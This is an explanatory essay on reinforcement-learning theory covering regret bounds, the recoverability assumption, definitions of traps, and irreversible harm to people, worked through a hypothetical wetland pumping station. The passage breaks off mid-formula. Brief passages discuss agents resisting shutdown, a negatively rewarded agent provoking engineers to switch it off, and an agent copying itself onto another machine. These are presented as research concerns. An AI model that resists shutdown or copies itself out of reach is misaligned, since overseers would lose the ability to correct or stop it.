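# Traps for an Agent and Irreversible Harm to the World

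## Reward, regret and the assumption that mistakes can be undone

Learning theory studies how an agent can learn to act well in a world it does not know at the start. Some of its theorems guarantee that the agent will avoid traps, which are situations that permanently lower the reward it can still earn. Such a guarantee does not by itself show that the agent will avoid ruining others, and the question here is when protecting the agent's own reward also protects the people around it.

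### Agent, environment and reward

The theory belongs to reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the central aim as learning to act in a way that nearly maximises long-term reward, from noisy data and without an accurate description of the environment. At each time step the agent takes an *action*, and the environment returns an *observation* and a numerical *reward*. The *history* is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history.

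This vocabulary follows Leike's 2016 doctoral thesis on agents in very general environments, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. The thesis takes rewards to lie between 0 and 1. This is a minor restriction for bounded rewards, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change the best policy. Leike gives the example of a robot whose reward comes either from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal. The mathematics does not require rewards to reflect anyone's welfare.

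Suppose an agent runs a pumping station beside a wetland. The numbers in this example are invented, and each time step is one day. While the wetland is intact, the agent receives a reward of 0.5 a day, and people get a value of 1 a day from the wetland, for example from fishing or flood protection. The agent can permanently drain the wetland, which cuts people's value to 0.2 a day, starting that same day. Draining affects the agent's reward differently in cases A, B and C. Case D involves no draining. Instead, engineers may switch the agent off, after which its reward is 0 and people lose nothing.

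| Case | Event | Agent's reward per day, before and after | People's value per day, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agent drains the wetland | 0.5, then 0.6 | 1, then 0.2 |
| B | Agent drains the wetland | 0.5, then 0.1 | 1, then 0.2 |
| C | Agent drains the wetland | 0.5, then 0.5 | 1, then 0.2 |
| D | Engineers switch the agent off | 0.5, then 0 | 1, then 1 |

The last column is no part of the agent's reward in any of the cases.

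The pumping station is a small *Markov decision process* (MDP), meaning that the next observation and reward depend only on the action and the present situation, called the *state*. Cases A to C have two states, intact and drained. Most regret theory concerns MDPs, but Leike's thesis also covers environments where the agent sees only part of the state or where the whole past matters.

### Value and the effective horizon

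The *value* of a policy is the reward the agent can expect from now on if it follows that policy. An infinite sum of rewards may have no finite total, so the theory gives later rewards less weight. This is *discounting*. In its most common form, geometric discounting, a reward *k* steps ahead has weight γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. For a policy π that starts in state *s*,

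V^π(s) = (1 − γ) · E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ],

where E stands for the average over everything that may happen. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1, so that a steady 0.5 a day has value 0.5 whatever γ is. The *optimal value* V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from *s*. It is the exact form of what the plain words *attainable reward* express: the most an agent could still expect to earn from its present situation if it acted as well as possible.

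To judge a single action, take that action once and act optimally afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = (1 − γ) · r(s, a) + γ · E[ V*(next state) ].

V*(s) is the largest Q*(s, a) over the available actions, and V*(s) − Q*(s, a) is the value lost by choosing *a* instead of a best action. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025) uses the same recursion with a minimum in place of the maximum, because it is written for losses.

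Suppose γ = 0.99 and the wetland is intact. In case A, draining has Q* = 0.6, and leaving the wetland alone for one more day has Q* = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.599. Draining is optimal, and waiting a day lowers the agent's value by 0.001. In case B, draining has Q* = 0.1 and leaving the wetland alone has Q* = 0.5, so draining lowers the agent's value by 0.4. In case C, both actions have Q* = 0.5, and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

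Such an agent's *effective horizon* for a tolerance ε is the smallest number of steps after which at most a share ε of the total weight remains. For geometric discounting it is log ε / log γ, rounded up, and it stays the same as time passes. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 it is 459 days, and with γ = 0.999 it is 4,603. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, rewards beyond the horizon can change the agent's value by no more than ε. A loss of reward that comes only after fifteen years has almost no effect on the agent's value with either γ.

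Other ways of discounting give a horizon that grows with time. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) allows for them partly because people generally become less short-sighted as they age. Some guarantees hold for a fixed horizon but fail when the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age.

### Regret and asymptotic optimality

*Regret* is the total reward that a reference policy would have earned minus the total that the agent earned. Usually the reference is the best policy for the true environment, which the agent does not know. In Leike's definition the regret of π after *m* steps in environment μ is

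R_m(π, μ) = (highest expected total reward of any policy over *m* steps) − (expected total reward of π over *m* steps).

The sum is not discounted. Over 1,000 days in case B, an agent that drains the wetland on the first day earns 100 when it could have earned 500, so its regret is 400. In case A, an agent that never drains it has a regret of 100, and one that drains it on the first day has none. In both cases, draining on the first day makes people lose 800 over the same period, but the formula does not include that loss.

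Researchers look for algorithms with *sublinear* regret, meaning that regret divided by the number of steps goes to zero as the number of steps grows. For example, if regret equals the square root of the number of steps, it is about 32 after a thousand steps (0.032 a step) and 1,000 after a million (0.001 a step). Some regret is unavoidable because the agent has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know, and each trial may bring less reward than a familiar action would have.

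Lattimore and Hutter call a policy π *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, V* − V^π goes to zero along the history that π itself produces. They call it *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of that difference over time goes to zero. A weakly asymptotically optimal policy can make infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the fraction of time they take up goes to zero.

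Both versions are hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for the class of all deterministic computable environments and any computable discounting. With geometric discounting, a weakly asymptotically optimal policy exists, but no computer program can carry it out exactly. Leike gets further with Thompson sampling, a policy that acts partly at random. It draws one environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proves that this policy is asymptotically optimal *in mean* in any countable class of environments that contains the true one, meaning that the expected difference between V* and the policy's value goes to zero.

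A policy can have low regret without being asymptotically optimal. In Leike's example, an agent chooses between two slot machines, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. A policy that picks the bad machine on steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on has a regret of only 10 after a thousand steps. But on each of those steps its value is at least 1 − γ below the optimum, so the gap does not converge to zero and the policy is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

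Regret and asymptotic optimality also diverge in the opposite direction, which matters more for the question of ruin. Both V* and V^π are measured from wherever the agent now is. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that has entered an inescapable "hell" state therefore still counts as optimal, because every policy does equally badly from there. In case B, the agent that drains on the first day has V* = V^π = 0.1 from the second day on, so it fully meets the asymptotic standard even though its regret grows by 0.4 a day without end.

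### Why the bounds assume recovery

Most regret bounds assume that the agent can recover from every mistake, and without some such assumption they would be false. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether it is in case A or case B. Until it drains the wetland it earns 0.5 a day in both, so waiting teaches it nothing. Let *q* be the expected share of days on which the wetland is already drained. The agent behaves the same way in both cases until it drains, so *q* is the same in both. Its regret per day is 0.1 × (1 − q) in case A and 0.4 × q in case B, and no *q* makes both zero. The larger of the two is smallest at q = 0.2, where both are 0.08, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a regret below 0.08 a day, however long it runs. Leike gives a more extreme example, which goes back to Hutter. One first action leads to reward 1 forever, the other leads to reward 0 forever, and two possible environments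 differ only in which action is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They write that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that any error is recoverable.

The most direct way to ensure that an agent can recover from mistakes is to reset it. In the episodic setting, the world returns to its starting point after a set number of steps, and the agent tries again. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses this setting, with an algorithm that knows the start state and the episode length in advance. Resetting is a reasonable assumption for an agent in a simulator, but an agent that drains a real wetland cannot restore it by starting a new episode.

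Without resets, theorists usually restrict the environment. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) explains that sublinear regret against the best long-run average reward needs a structural assumption, such as that the MDP is *communicating*, meaning that from any state some policy leads to any other. The *diameter* D of an MDP is the expected number of steps the quickest policy takes to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. In the classic lower bound, regret over T steps grows at least as fast as √(D·S·A·T), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. At the pumping station, no policy leads from drained back to intact, so D is infinite. Some results need only a *weakly communicating* MDP, which may contain states that the agent cannot return to, provided that every policy eventually leaves them for good.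 The pumping station is not weakly communicating either, because the agent can keep the wetland intact for ever.

A less visible route is to change what regret measures. The *γ-regret* that Zamir and colleagues study takes the optimal value of the agent's current state minus the reward it receives there, and sums this over all steps. This yields sublinear bounds with no structural assumption. Plaut and colleagues count it, together with asymptotic optimality, as a form of the recovery assumption, since the measure leaves out the lasting effects of past errors. Case B supports their view. If the agent drains on the first day, its ordinary regret after 1,000 days is 400, while its γ-regret is 0.4, all from that first day.

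Leike states the assumption in terms of reward. An environment is *recoverable* if, however badly an agent has behaved up to time *t*, the reward it can still attain approaches, as *t* grows, the reward attainable by an agent that has behaved optimally. He proves that in a recoverable environment asymptotic optimality in mean implies sublinear regret, under three conditions on the discounting: every step has positive weight, the weights never rise, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. Geometric discounting meets these conditions but makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Its effective horizon never lengthens, so an agent that recovers slowly from a mistake loses as large a share of its value late in life as early on.

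Case B is not recoverable, because draining the wetland permanently lowers the attainable reward from 0.5 to 0.1. Cases A and C are recoverable, because the attainable reward is the same whether or not the agent has drained the wetland (0.6 in A and 0.5 in C). They meet the condition even though the wetland is gone for good, since the agent only has to be able to recover its reward. Requiring a communicating MDP is stricter and excludes all three cases, because the agent must then be able to get from any state of the world to any other.

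Instead of assuming that errors are recoverable, one can give the agent a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy that it can ask to choose an action for it. At the pumping station this might be an engineer who knows the wetland. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's from the same starting state, and they allow the mentor to be suboptimal. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero. Regret against the mentor can be negative. If the engineer would have left the wetland alone in case A, an agent that drains it on the first day ends 1,000 days with a regret of −100.

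## Traps: lasting loss of the agent's own reward

In case B at the pumping station, draining the wetland permanently cuts the agent's attainable reward from 0.5 a day to 0.1. The drained wetland is therefore a *trap* for this agent, meaning a situation that permanently lowers the agent's attainable reward once the agent enters it. Researchers also use the word in other senses, and under one common definition the drained wetland is a trap in cases A and C too, where the agent loses nothing.

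### Definitions by reachability and by reward

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) is best known for its theorem that thorough exploration ends in the agent's destruction or incapacity. In it, Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe a trap as a set of states from which the agent cannot reach the remaining states. This description does not involve reward. An environment without traps is *ergodic*, which in their usage means that the MDP is communicating. They write that an ergodic environment holds no real danger, because the agent can recover from every mistake. They treat only some non-ergodic environments as dangerous.

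*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that accompanies a program for trying out theoretical agents in small simulated worlds, defines a trap as an *absorbing* state (one with no transitions leading out of it) that also has very low reward. Elsewhere, the thesis informally explains ergodicity as the absence of traps, which amounts to the reachability definition. The two definitions agree only if every place the agent cannot leave also has very low reward.

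Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, a paper about agents that can hand a decision to an advisor, defines traps through value. In the informal version, a trap is a state that, once reached, forces the agent's regret to grow at least linearly with time. The formal version concerns actions in a finite MDP. Write V(s, γ) and Q(s, a, γ) for the V* and Q* used so far, with the discount factor γ shown because it is about to vary. Then

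V⁰(s) = limit of V(s, γ) as γ → 1,

Q⁰(s, a) = limit of Q(s, a, γ) as γ → 1,

A⁰(s) = the set of actions *a* for which Q⁰(s, a) is largest.

The limits exist because the states and actions are finite in number. A⁰(s) is the set of actions that do not enter traps, and any action outside it destroys value in the long run. (Kosoy attaches rewards to states instead of actions, so that draining the wetland pays from the next day on. In the limit this makes no difference.)

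Taking the limit as γ approaches 1 separates lasting losses from temporary ones. Suppose the agent can close the station for 30 days of repairs, during which it earns nothing, and then run it as before at 0.5 a day. Closing lowers the agent's value by 0.13 if γ = 0.99, by about 0.015 if γ = 0.999, and by nothing in the limit. Draining in case B lowers it by 0.4 for every γ. Kosoy gives a rough upper bound on the loss from a non-fatal error like closing the station, which is (1 − γ) times the steepest rate at which any state's optimal value changes as the discount factor moves from γ towards 1. In a finite MDP, this bound shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

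### A door that locks behind the agent

Suppose the station has two control rooms, and the agent earns 0.5 a day in either. If it goes through the door from the first room to the second, it can never return, so the second room is a trap under the reachability definition. It is not a trap under Aslanides's definition, because the agent earns no less there than before. It is also not a trap under Kosoy's, because Q⁰ is 0.5 for both going through and staying, and both actions belong to A⁰.

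In a finite MDP, if an action lowers long-run value, then at least one of the states it may lead to has no certain way back. If there were a certain way back from all of them, the agent would return in a finite time on average, and the reward it lost in the meantime would vanish in the limit, just as the reward lost to repairs does. So a trap in Kosoy's sense always involves a step that the agent cannot be sure of undoing. The converse is false, because a step that the agent cannot undo may leave its long-run value unchanged.

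Aslanides's definition and Kosoy's can also differ on what counts as a trap. If an agent's reward falls permanently from 0.9 to 0.6, and it can still move among several states that all give 0.6, it has lost long-run value without entering an absorbing state or earning a very low reward. Conversely, if every state in a world gives a reward of 0.1, an absorbing state fits Aslanides's description, but an agent loses nothing by entering it. Kosoy's definition compares the agent's prospects with what it could otherwise have had, as does the plain definition of a trap, which uses the word *lower*.

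When outcomes are random, an action that does not count as entering a trap can still leave the agent in one. Suppose the agent must start an old pump by one of two methods, which wreck the station for good with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. If the pump starts properly, the agent earns 1 a day from then on, and if the station is wrecked it earns 0. Q⁰ is 0.9 for the safer method and 0.8 for the other, so the safer method belongs to A⁰ and, in Kosoy's terms, does not enter a trap. Yet one time in ten it wrecks the station, and the agent is then in a trap, with no reward ever again, despite having made no mistake.

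For the four cases at the pumping station, the definitions give these answers.

| Case | Agent's reward per day, before and after | Earlier state out of reach | Absorbing state with very low reward | Long-run value falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, draining | 0.5, then 0.6 | yes | no | no |
| B, draining | 0.5, then 0.1 | yes | yes | yes |
| C, draining | 0.5, then 0.5 | yes | no | no |
| D, switching off | 0.5, then 0 | yes | yes | yes |

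Draining is therefore a trap only in B, and being switched off is a trap in D. Case D differs from the others because the engineers throw the switch, not the agent. If they do so regardless of its behaviour, every action has the same Q⁰ and belongs to A⁰, although the agent still ends up in a trap. If some actions make switching off less likely, those actions have the higher Q⁰, which is why people worry that agents may resist being switched off.

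A trap is not necessarily the same thing as the agent's destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave open what destruction is, and mention two possible meanings, that all future rewards are 0 or that future observations and rewards no longer depend on the agent's actions. Being switched off in case D fits both. Draining in case A fits the second, since the drained station gives a reward of 0.6 whatever the agent does, but the agent is better off than before. They also describe an agent that arranges for a copy of itself to run on another machine, after which the original receives empty observations and no reward. On some theories of personal identity this agent has not been destroyed, but it is in a trap as measured by the original's own reward.

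### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

An agent that knew which actions lead into traps could avoid them. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem of Plaut and colleagues, the agent's observations don't show which action gives lasting high reward and which gives lasting low reward. The agent could find out by trying one, but it could not then go back and choose again.

Let the two rewards be 1 and 0, and let *p* be the probability that the agent picks action 1. The agent's expected regret per step is 1 − *p* if action 1 leads to Heaven and *p* if action 2 does. One of these is always at least 0.5, so no algorithm can guarantee a lower expected regret than a coin toss does, however long the agent runs and however much it computes. Letting the agent decline to choose helps only in part. An agent that does not know whether it is in case A or case B still cannot guarantee a regret below 0.08 a day, even if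 it can leave the wetland alone for as long as it likes. As Plaut and colleagues explain, an untried action may lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither safely ignore it nor safely try it.

Kosoy gives a version in which only the bad outcome is permanent. As long as the agent takes action *a*, it stays in its first state and earns 1 per step. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to a second state and earns 0 forever. A second environment is the same with *a* and *b* exchanged. An agent that knows these are the only two possibilities can tell which one it is in after a single step, but that step may trap it, so every algorithm still has linear regret in at least one of the two environments.

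The agent lacks information from sources other than its own trials. Plaut and colleagues find two approaches in the literature besides assuming that every error is recoverable. One is to supply prior knowledge, and the other is to let the agent ask for help. Some work on prior knowledge assumes that the agent knows from the start exactly which actions cause catastrophe. Other work assumes that it knows one fully safe policy and that someone resets it periodically. Kosoy argues that prior knowledge is not a strong assumption for any task that a person can accomplish, since people already have the knowledge and the hard part is transferring it to the algorithm. Because much of this knowledge is complex and partly intuitive, Kosoy prefers a human in the loop to a formal specification. The argument is much weaker for tasks that nobody has yet performed, where the person in the loop may know no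 more about the untried action than the agent does.

### The same event under another reward function

Cases A, B and C have the same states, actions and transitions. They differ only in what the agent earns once the wetland is dry, so that difference alone determines whether draining is a trap. Whether the agent is in a trap therefore depends on its reward function as well as the environment, while the environment alone determines whether it can return to an earlier state. If the agent's reward were people's value from the wetland, draining would be a trap in all three cases, since that value falls from 1 to 0.2 a day. With this reward, being switched off in case D would not be a trap, because people's value stays at 1, provided that the reward is still counted after the agent stops.

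Researchers' examples can hide this dependence on the agent's own reward. Plaut and colleagues motivate their work with medical mistakes, discriminatory sentencing and car crashes. They call such errors irreparable because, for example, a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. These errors mainly harm people, and they are traps for the agent only if they also permanently lower its own reward.

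Shifting or rescaling the reward in ways that leave the best policy unchanged also leaves A⁰ unchanged. This holds as long as every outcome has a reward, but the agent's own end may not have one.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study this exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment at once and gives more weight to the simpler ones. For technical reasons connected with programs that never halt, the probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation and reward may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the agent's estimate that it will die at that step, where death means that it receives no further observation and takes no further action. If ν(e | h, a) is the probability of receiving *e* after history *h* and action *a*, the probability of death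 is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a).

The agent's value is a sum over the observations and rewards that arrive, so a future in which none arrives adds 0. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value in a second environment, where the missing probability leads to an absorbing death state in which the reward is always 0. The agent therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, even though no designer specified that reward.

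Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its environment and always has at least one action whose value is not 0. If all rewards are non-negative and bounded, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, because that action is worth 0 and some other action is worth more. If all rewards are negative and bounded, the agent takes such an action whenever it has one, because every alternative is worth less than 0.

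Suppose that in case D the agent can reach its own off switch and receives no reward once it is off. Running is worth 0.5 and being off is worth 0, so being off is a trap. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes running worth −0.5, but being off is still worth 0 because there is no reward to subtract from. The agent then gains by switching itself off. Subtracting 0.5 instead makes both worth 0, and the agent is indifferent. These shifts do not affect case B, because they change the rewards before and after draining by the same amount and the gap stays at 0.4.

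The reversal disappears if the model includes an off state with its own reward. Subtracting 1 from every reward then turns the off state's 0 into −1, so being switched off is as bad as it was. Martin and colleagues point out that such a shift does not change the relative value of two policies when the probabilities add up to 1. So the effect arises because the reward for death is left implicit, and it would arise in any program that stops adding up reward when the agent stops. Designers can avoid it by choosing a reward for the off state, but nothing about the pumping station determines the right number, and their choice determines whether being switched off is a trap.

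Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would end itself once it was competent enough, and its designers would not have to specify in advance which acts it must never commit. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. For example, an agent at the pumping station that earned −0.5 a day and could not reach its own switch would gain from any misconduct that made the engineers switch it off.

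Death also differs from other traps because the agent cannot learn from falling into it. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a safe one that is otherwise identical, and prove that as long as AIXI survives, the probability it gives the risky one relative to the safe one never rises. Suppose the risky environment has a 1% chance of death every day, and the agent starts out thinking the two equally likely. After surviving 300 days, it gives the risky one a probability of about 5%, even though the daily danger has not changed. But if one action is always safe and another is certain death, an agent that keeps to the safe action gets no evidence either way, and it goes on believing that the other action might kill it.

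### Losses that come late

Discounting can also remove a trap. In a variant of case B, draining gives a reward of 0.6 a day for 1,000 days, after which the dried-out ground subsides, the pumps fail, and the agent gets 0.1 a day for ever. Draining at once is worth 0.6 − 0.5 · γ^1000, and never draining is worth 0.5. With γ = 0.999, draining is worth about 0.42, so the agent leaves the wetland alone. With γ = 0.99, it is worth just under 0.6, so the agent drains on the first day, because the subsidence lies well beyond its effective horizon of 459 days. By day 1,001 it is as badly off as the agent in the original case B, although it never chose an action with a lower discounted value over one with a higher value.

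The optimal action changes from draining to not draining at γ ≈ 0.9984. Every finite MDP has such a threshold, above which the set of optimal actions stays the same as γ approaches 1. Actions optimal above it are called *Blackwell optimal*, and Kosoy's results apply only to discount factors above the threshold. In the limit, Q⁰ is 0.1 for draining and 0.5 for leaving the wetland alone, so draining enters a trap in Kosoy's sense. In undiscounted total reward, an agent that drains on the first day stays ahead of one that never drains until day 1,250, then falls behind by a further 0.4 each day.

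Taking the limit has the opposite weakness, because it ignores any loss that eventually ends. Suppose an accident closes the station for 30 years, after which the agent again earns 0.5 a day. The attainable reward recovers, so the closure is not a trap and does not lower Q⁰. Yet for an agent with γ = 0.999, the closure is almost exactly as bad as being switched off for good.

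## Irreversible harm to people and the wider world

If the agent drains the wetland, people lose 0.8 a day for ever in cases A, B and C, but draining it is a trap for the agent only in case B. Describing the loss in A and C requires a concept that does not refer to the agent's reward. The usual name for it is "irreversible harm", which people use to mean three different things: a change that nobody can undo, a loss to someone, and a loss so grave that nothing makes up for it. These can occur separately. If the agent goes through the control-room door that locks behind it, nobody can undo the change, but nobody loses anything. If it floods a farmer's field and spoils the harvest, the farmer suffers a loss, but the station's owner can pay for it.

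### Changes that nobody can undo

The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. So whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it. If the agent drains the wetland on Monday and could refill it on Tuesday, it can make "the wetland is full" true again, but not "the wetland was full all week". Environmentalists mean something narrower by irreversible damage, which Sunstein describes as a large alteration that is permanent or nearly so. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, so the alteration must also do harm of some size before it calls for special precautions.

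Irreversibility also comes in degrees, because people can restore many things with time and money. A cleared forest, for example, can grow back if someone pays for replanting. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) captures this with a function that a program learns by observing a simulated world. The program fits the function so that its value rises, on average, as time passes, which gives high values to states that tend to come late. Breaking a vase raises the value, and breaking a hundred vases raises it about a hundred times as much. The result depends on who is acting in the simulated world. If a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, kept turning broken vases into whole ones, the value might rise when a vase is mended instead. The paper therefore uses an agent that acts at random, because random movements hardly ever mend a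 vase.

"Nobody can undo it" is therefore always a claim about particular people with particular means. At the pumping station the claim is as strong as possible, because no policy refills the wetland. But none of this takes anybody's interests into account. Breaking a vase that its owner was about to throw away raises the function as much as breaking a treasured one, and penalties for side effects have the same problem.

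### The value of keeping an option open

An irreversible change may be a loss even before it harms anyone, because it removes a choice. Two economics papers developed this idea in the same year. In Sunstein's retelling, the example in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is a redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve or open to clear-cutting, without yet knowing what each option is worth. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers public forests in the path of a ring road around Paris. Henry shows that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

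Suppose a water authority must decide whether to drain a wetland this decade. If it keeps the wetland, it can decide again next decade. Draining now brings a benefit of 10 this decade and 50 in the next, while keeping the wetland brings nothing this decade. Next decade the intact wetland will be worth 90 if floods are frequent and 0 if not. Both are equally likely, and by then the authority will know which is true.

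Draining the wetland now is worth 10 + 50 = 60, while keeping it for now is worth 70 on average. By next decade the authority will have learned whether floods are frequent or rare. If they are frequent it will keep the wetland and get 90, and if they are rare it will drain it and get 50. An authority that works with averages overlooks what it will have learned. It values keeping the wetland at 50 at most, because the wetland's average worth next decade is 45 and draining it then would bring 50. So it drains now and gets 10 less on average.

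The difference between 70 and 50 is the *option value* of not draining yet. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If K is next decade's benefit from keeping the wetland and D the benefit from having drained it,

option value = E[ max(K, D) ] − max( E[K], E[D] ).

The value of learning before deciding is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well in every case as someone who chooses before. The gain from acting now can still outweigh it. If draining brought 25 this decade instead of 10, draining now would bring a total of 75 against 70 for waiting, and the authority should drain at once. The value is zero if nothing the authority could learn would change its choice. If the intact wetland were worth at most 40, for example, the authority would drain it next decade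 whatever it learned. The OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis lists the chance to gather new information as a necessary condition for this value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turns this into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Regulators who face an irreversible harm, and lack information about its size and likelihood, should pay for an option to prevent it later. The rule gives no clear answer when both courses are irreversible. Draining a wetland is irreversible, but so is spending money on a flood barrier, and this can be a reason to postpone the barrier. Sunstein also cites an American case in which a ban on a logging road would have prevented the removal of diseased trees and let the infection spread through the forest. Economists also disagree about how widely the preference for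 flexibility holds when a decision-maker can choose how much to invest, rather than only whether to invest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than most had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

For an agent, it matters most whose benefits go into K and D. An agent that computes option value from its own reward keeps options open for itself. In case C its reward is 0.5 with or without the wetland, so the option value is zero. The option value is also zero for an agent that cannot tell case A from case B, because it learns nothing by waiting. If that agent thinks case A is nine times as likely as case B, it expects 0.55 a day from draining and 0.5 from waiting, so it drains the wetland on the first day.

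### Losses that nothing makes up for

Sunstein's 2008 essay distinguishes losing a valuable option from an *incommensurable* loss, in which the thing lost is different in kind from anything offered in its place. People who mourn an extinct species usually have the second kind of irreversibility in mind. For example, no sum of money is equivalent to a tiger species. On one view in environmental ethics, an artificial watercourse does not replace a wild river, because people value the river partly for its origins and history.

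Incommensurable goods are not infinitely valuable. People who love the sea will pay only so much to reach a beach, and parents take some precautions for their children but not others. Sunstein concludes that incommensurability is a way of thinking about a choice and does not imply any particular policy. American courts have used something close to this idea in deciding when to halt a project before trial. In 1987 the Supreme Court refused to presume that all environmental damage is irreparable, but it observed that money can seldom remedy such damage adequately.

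A reward function fits this idea poorly because it adds everything up on one scale. At the pumping station, a cinema worth 0.8 a day to people would cancel the whole loss from draining. Someone who thinks the wetland has no substitute will want a record of its loss that no later gain can cancel. A set of histories can serve as that record, because a course of events either belongs to the set or does not. Since the loss is not infinite, one can still accept a small probability of it in return for something else.

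### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

To say that an agent caused a loss, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The standard definition in philosophy is the *counterfactual comparative account*, by which an action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn it into a formula. They compare the agent's action *a* with a default action *ā*, which need not be doing nothing. For a drug the natural default is a placebo, and for a negligent doctor it is standard clinical practice. If *y* is the actual outcome and U the person's utility, the harm is

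h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) · max{ 0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y) },

where the sum runs over the outcomes *y** that the default might have produced. The probability depends on *y* because the actual outcome is evidence about the person. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival rates are therefore the same, at 80%. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, so its expected harm is 0. Half of those killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. Its expected benefit is also higher, 0.4 against 0.3. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's gain in expected utility over the default always equals its expected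 benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept extra harm in exchange for an equal extra benefit, and is indifferent between these two treatments.

They call an action *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful. An agent that maximises U − λh, for any positive λ, avoids such actions in every environment. The main theorems concern objectives that leave *h* out. A *factual* objective, such as discounted reward, is the average of some function of context, action and outcome, which one can compute from data without knowing what the default would have led to. For every factual objective, some change in the environment makes maximising that objective strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains in the changed environment. The theorem assumes that the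 person's preferences depend on outcomes to some degree. For the default and two other actions, the best outcome under any one of them must be better than the worst outcome under any other.

The two treatments show why a carefully chosen reward does not solve this problem. Suppose designers know that treatment 2 kills people and give a lower reward for deaths that follow it. The agent then chooses treatment 1. Then the disease changes, so that treatment 1 cures 80% and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Both survival rates are still 80%, and an agent that retrains gets the same figures as before. It keeps choosing treatment 1, which now kills people who would have lived.

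Making the agent averse to risk does not help either. In another of their examples, Alice has an $80 investment with an uncertain return, and her AI assistant knows a trade that would add $10 for certain. A variance-averse assistant never makes the trade. It would instead shrink or cancel the investment, because its objective does not distinguish losses the assistant causes from losses the market would have caused anyway.

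These results show that some change in the environment makes a given objective harmful, but not that such a change is likely. They also cover only a single action by a single agent, and the harm formula requires a causal model of how actions lead to outcomes, which is often unavailable. With such a model, an agent can sometimes avoid much of the harm while losing little of the benefit. Richens and colleagues apply the method to data on the drug aripiprazole and find that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduces expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%.

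### The harm event and traps for people

The same ideas extend to an agent that acts many times. Let a *complete history* be the sequence s₀, a₁, s₁, …, a_t, s_t of actions and states of the world, including whatever the agent does not observe. Let u(s) be the value people get per day in state *s*, between 0 and 1. At the pumping station u is 1 when the wetland is intact and 0.2 when it is drained. Then, as in Kosoy's definition of traps but with u in place of the agent's reward, let

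W⁰(*s*) is the highest long-run value of *u* that any policy of the agent can reach from *s*, in the limit as γ → 1.

W⁰ is the value people can still attain. A *trap for people's interests* is a situation that, once entered, permanently lowers W⁰. The drained wetland is such a trap in cases A, B and C, but being switched off in case D is not.

Not every fall in W⁰ is the agent's doing, since a drought might cause one. The comparison with a default separates the two. For each step *k*, let

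d_k = Σ P(the state would have been s* under the default | history up to *k*) · max{ 0, W⁰(s*) − W⁰(s_k) },

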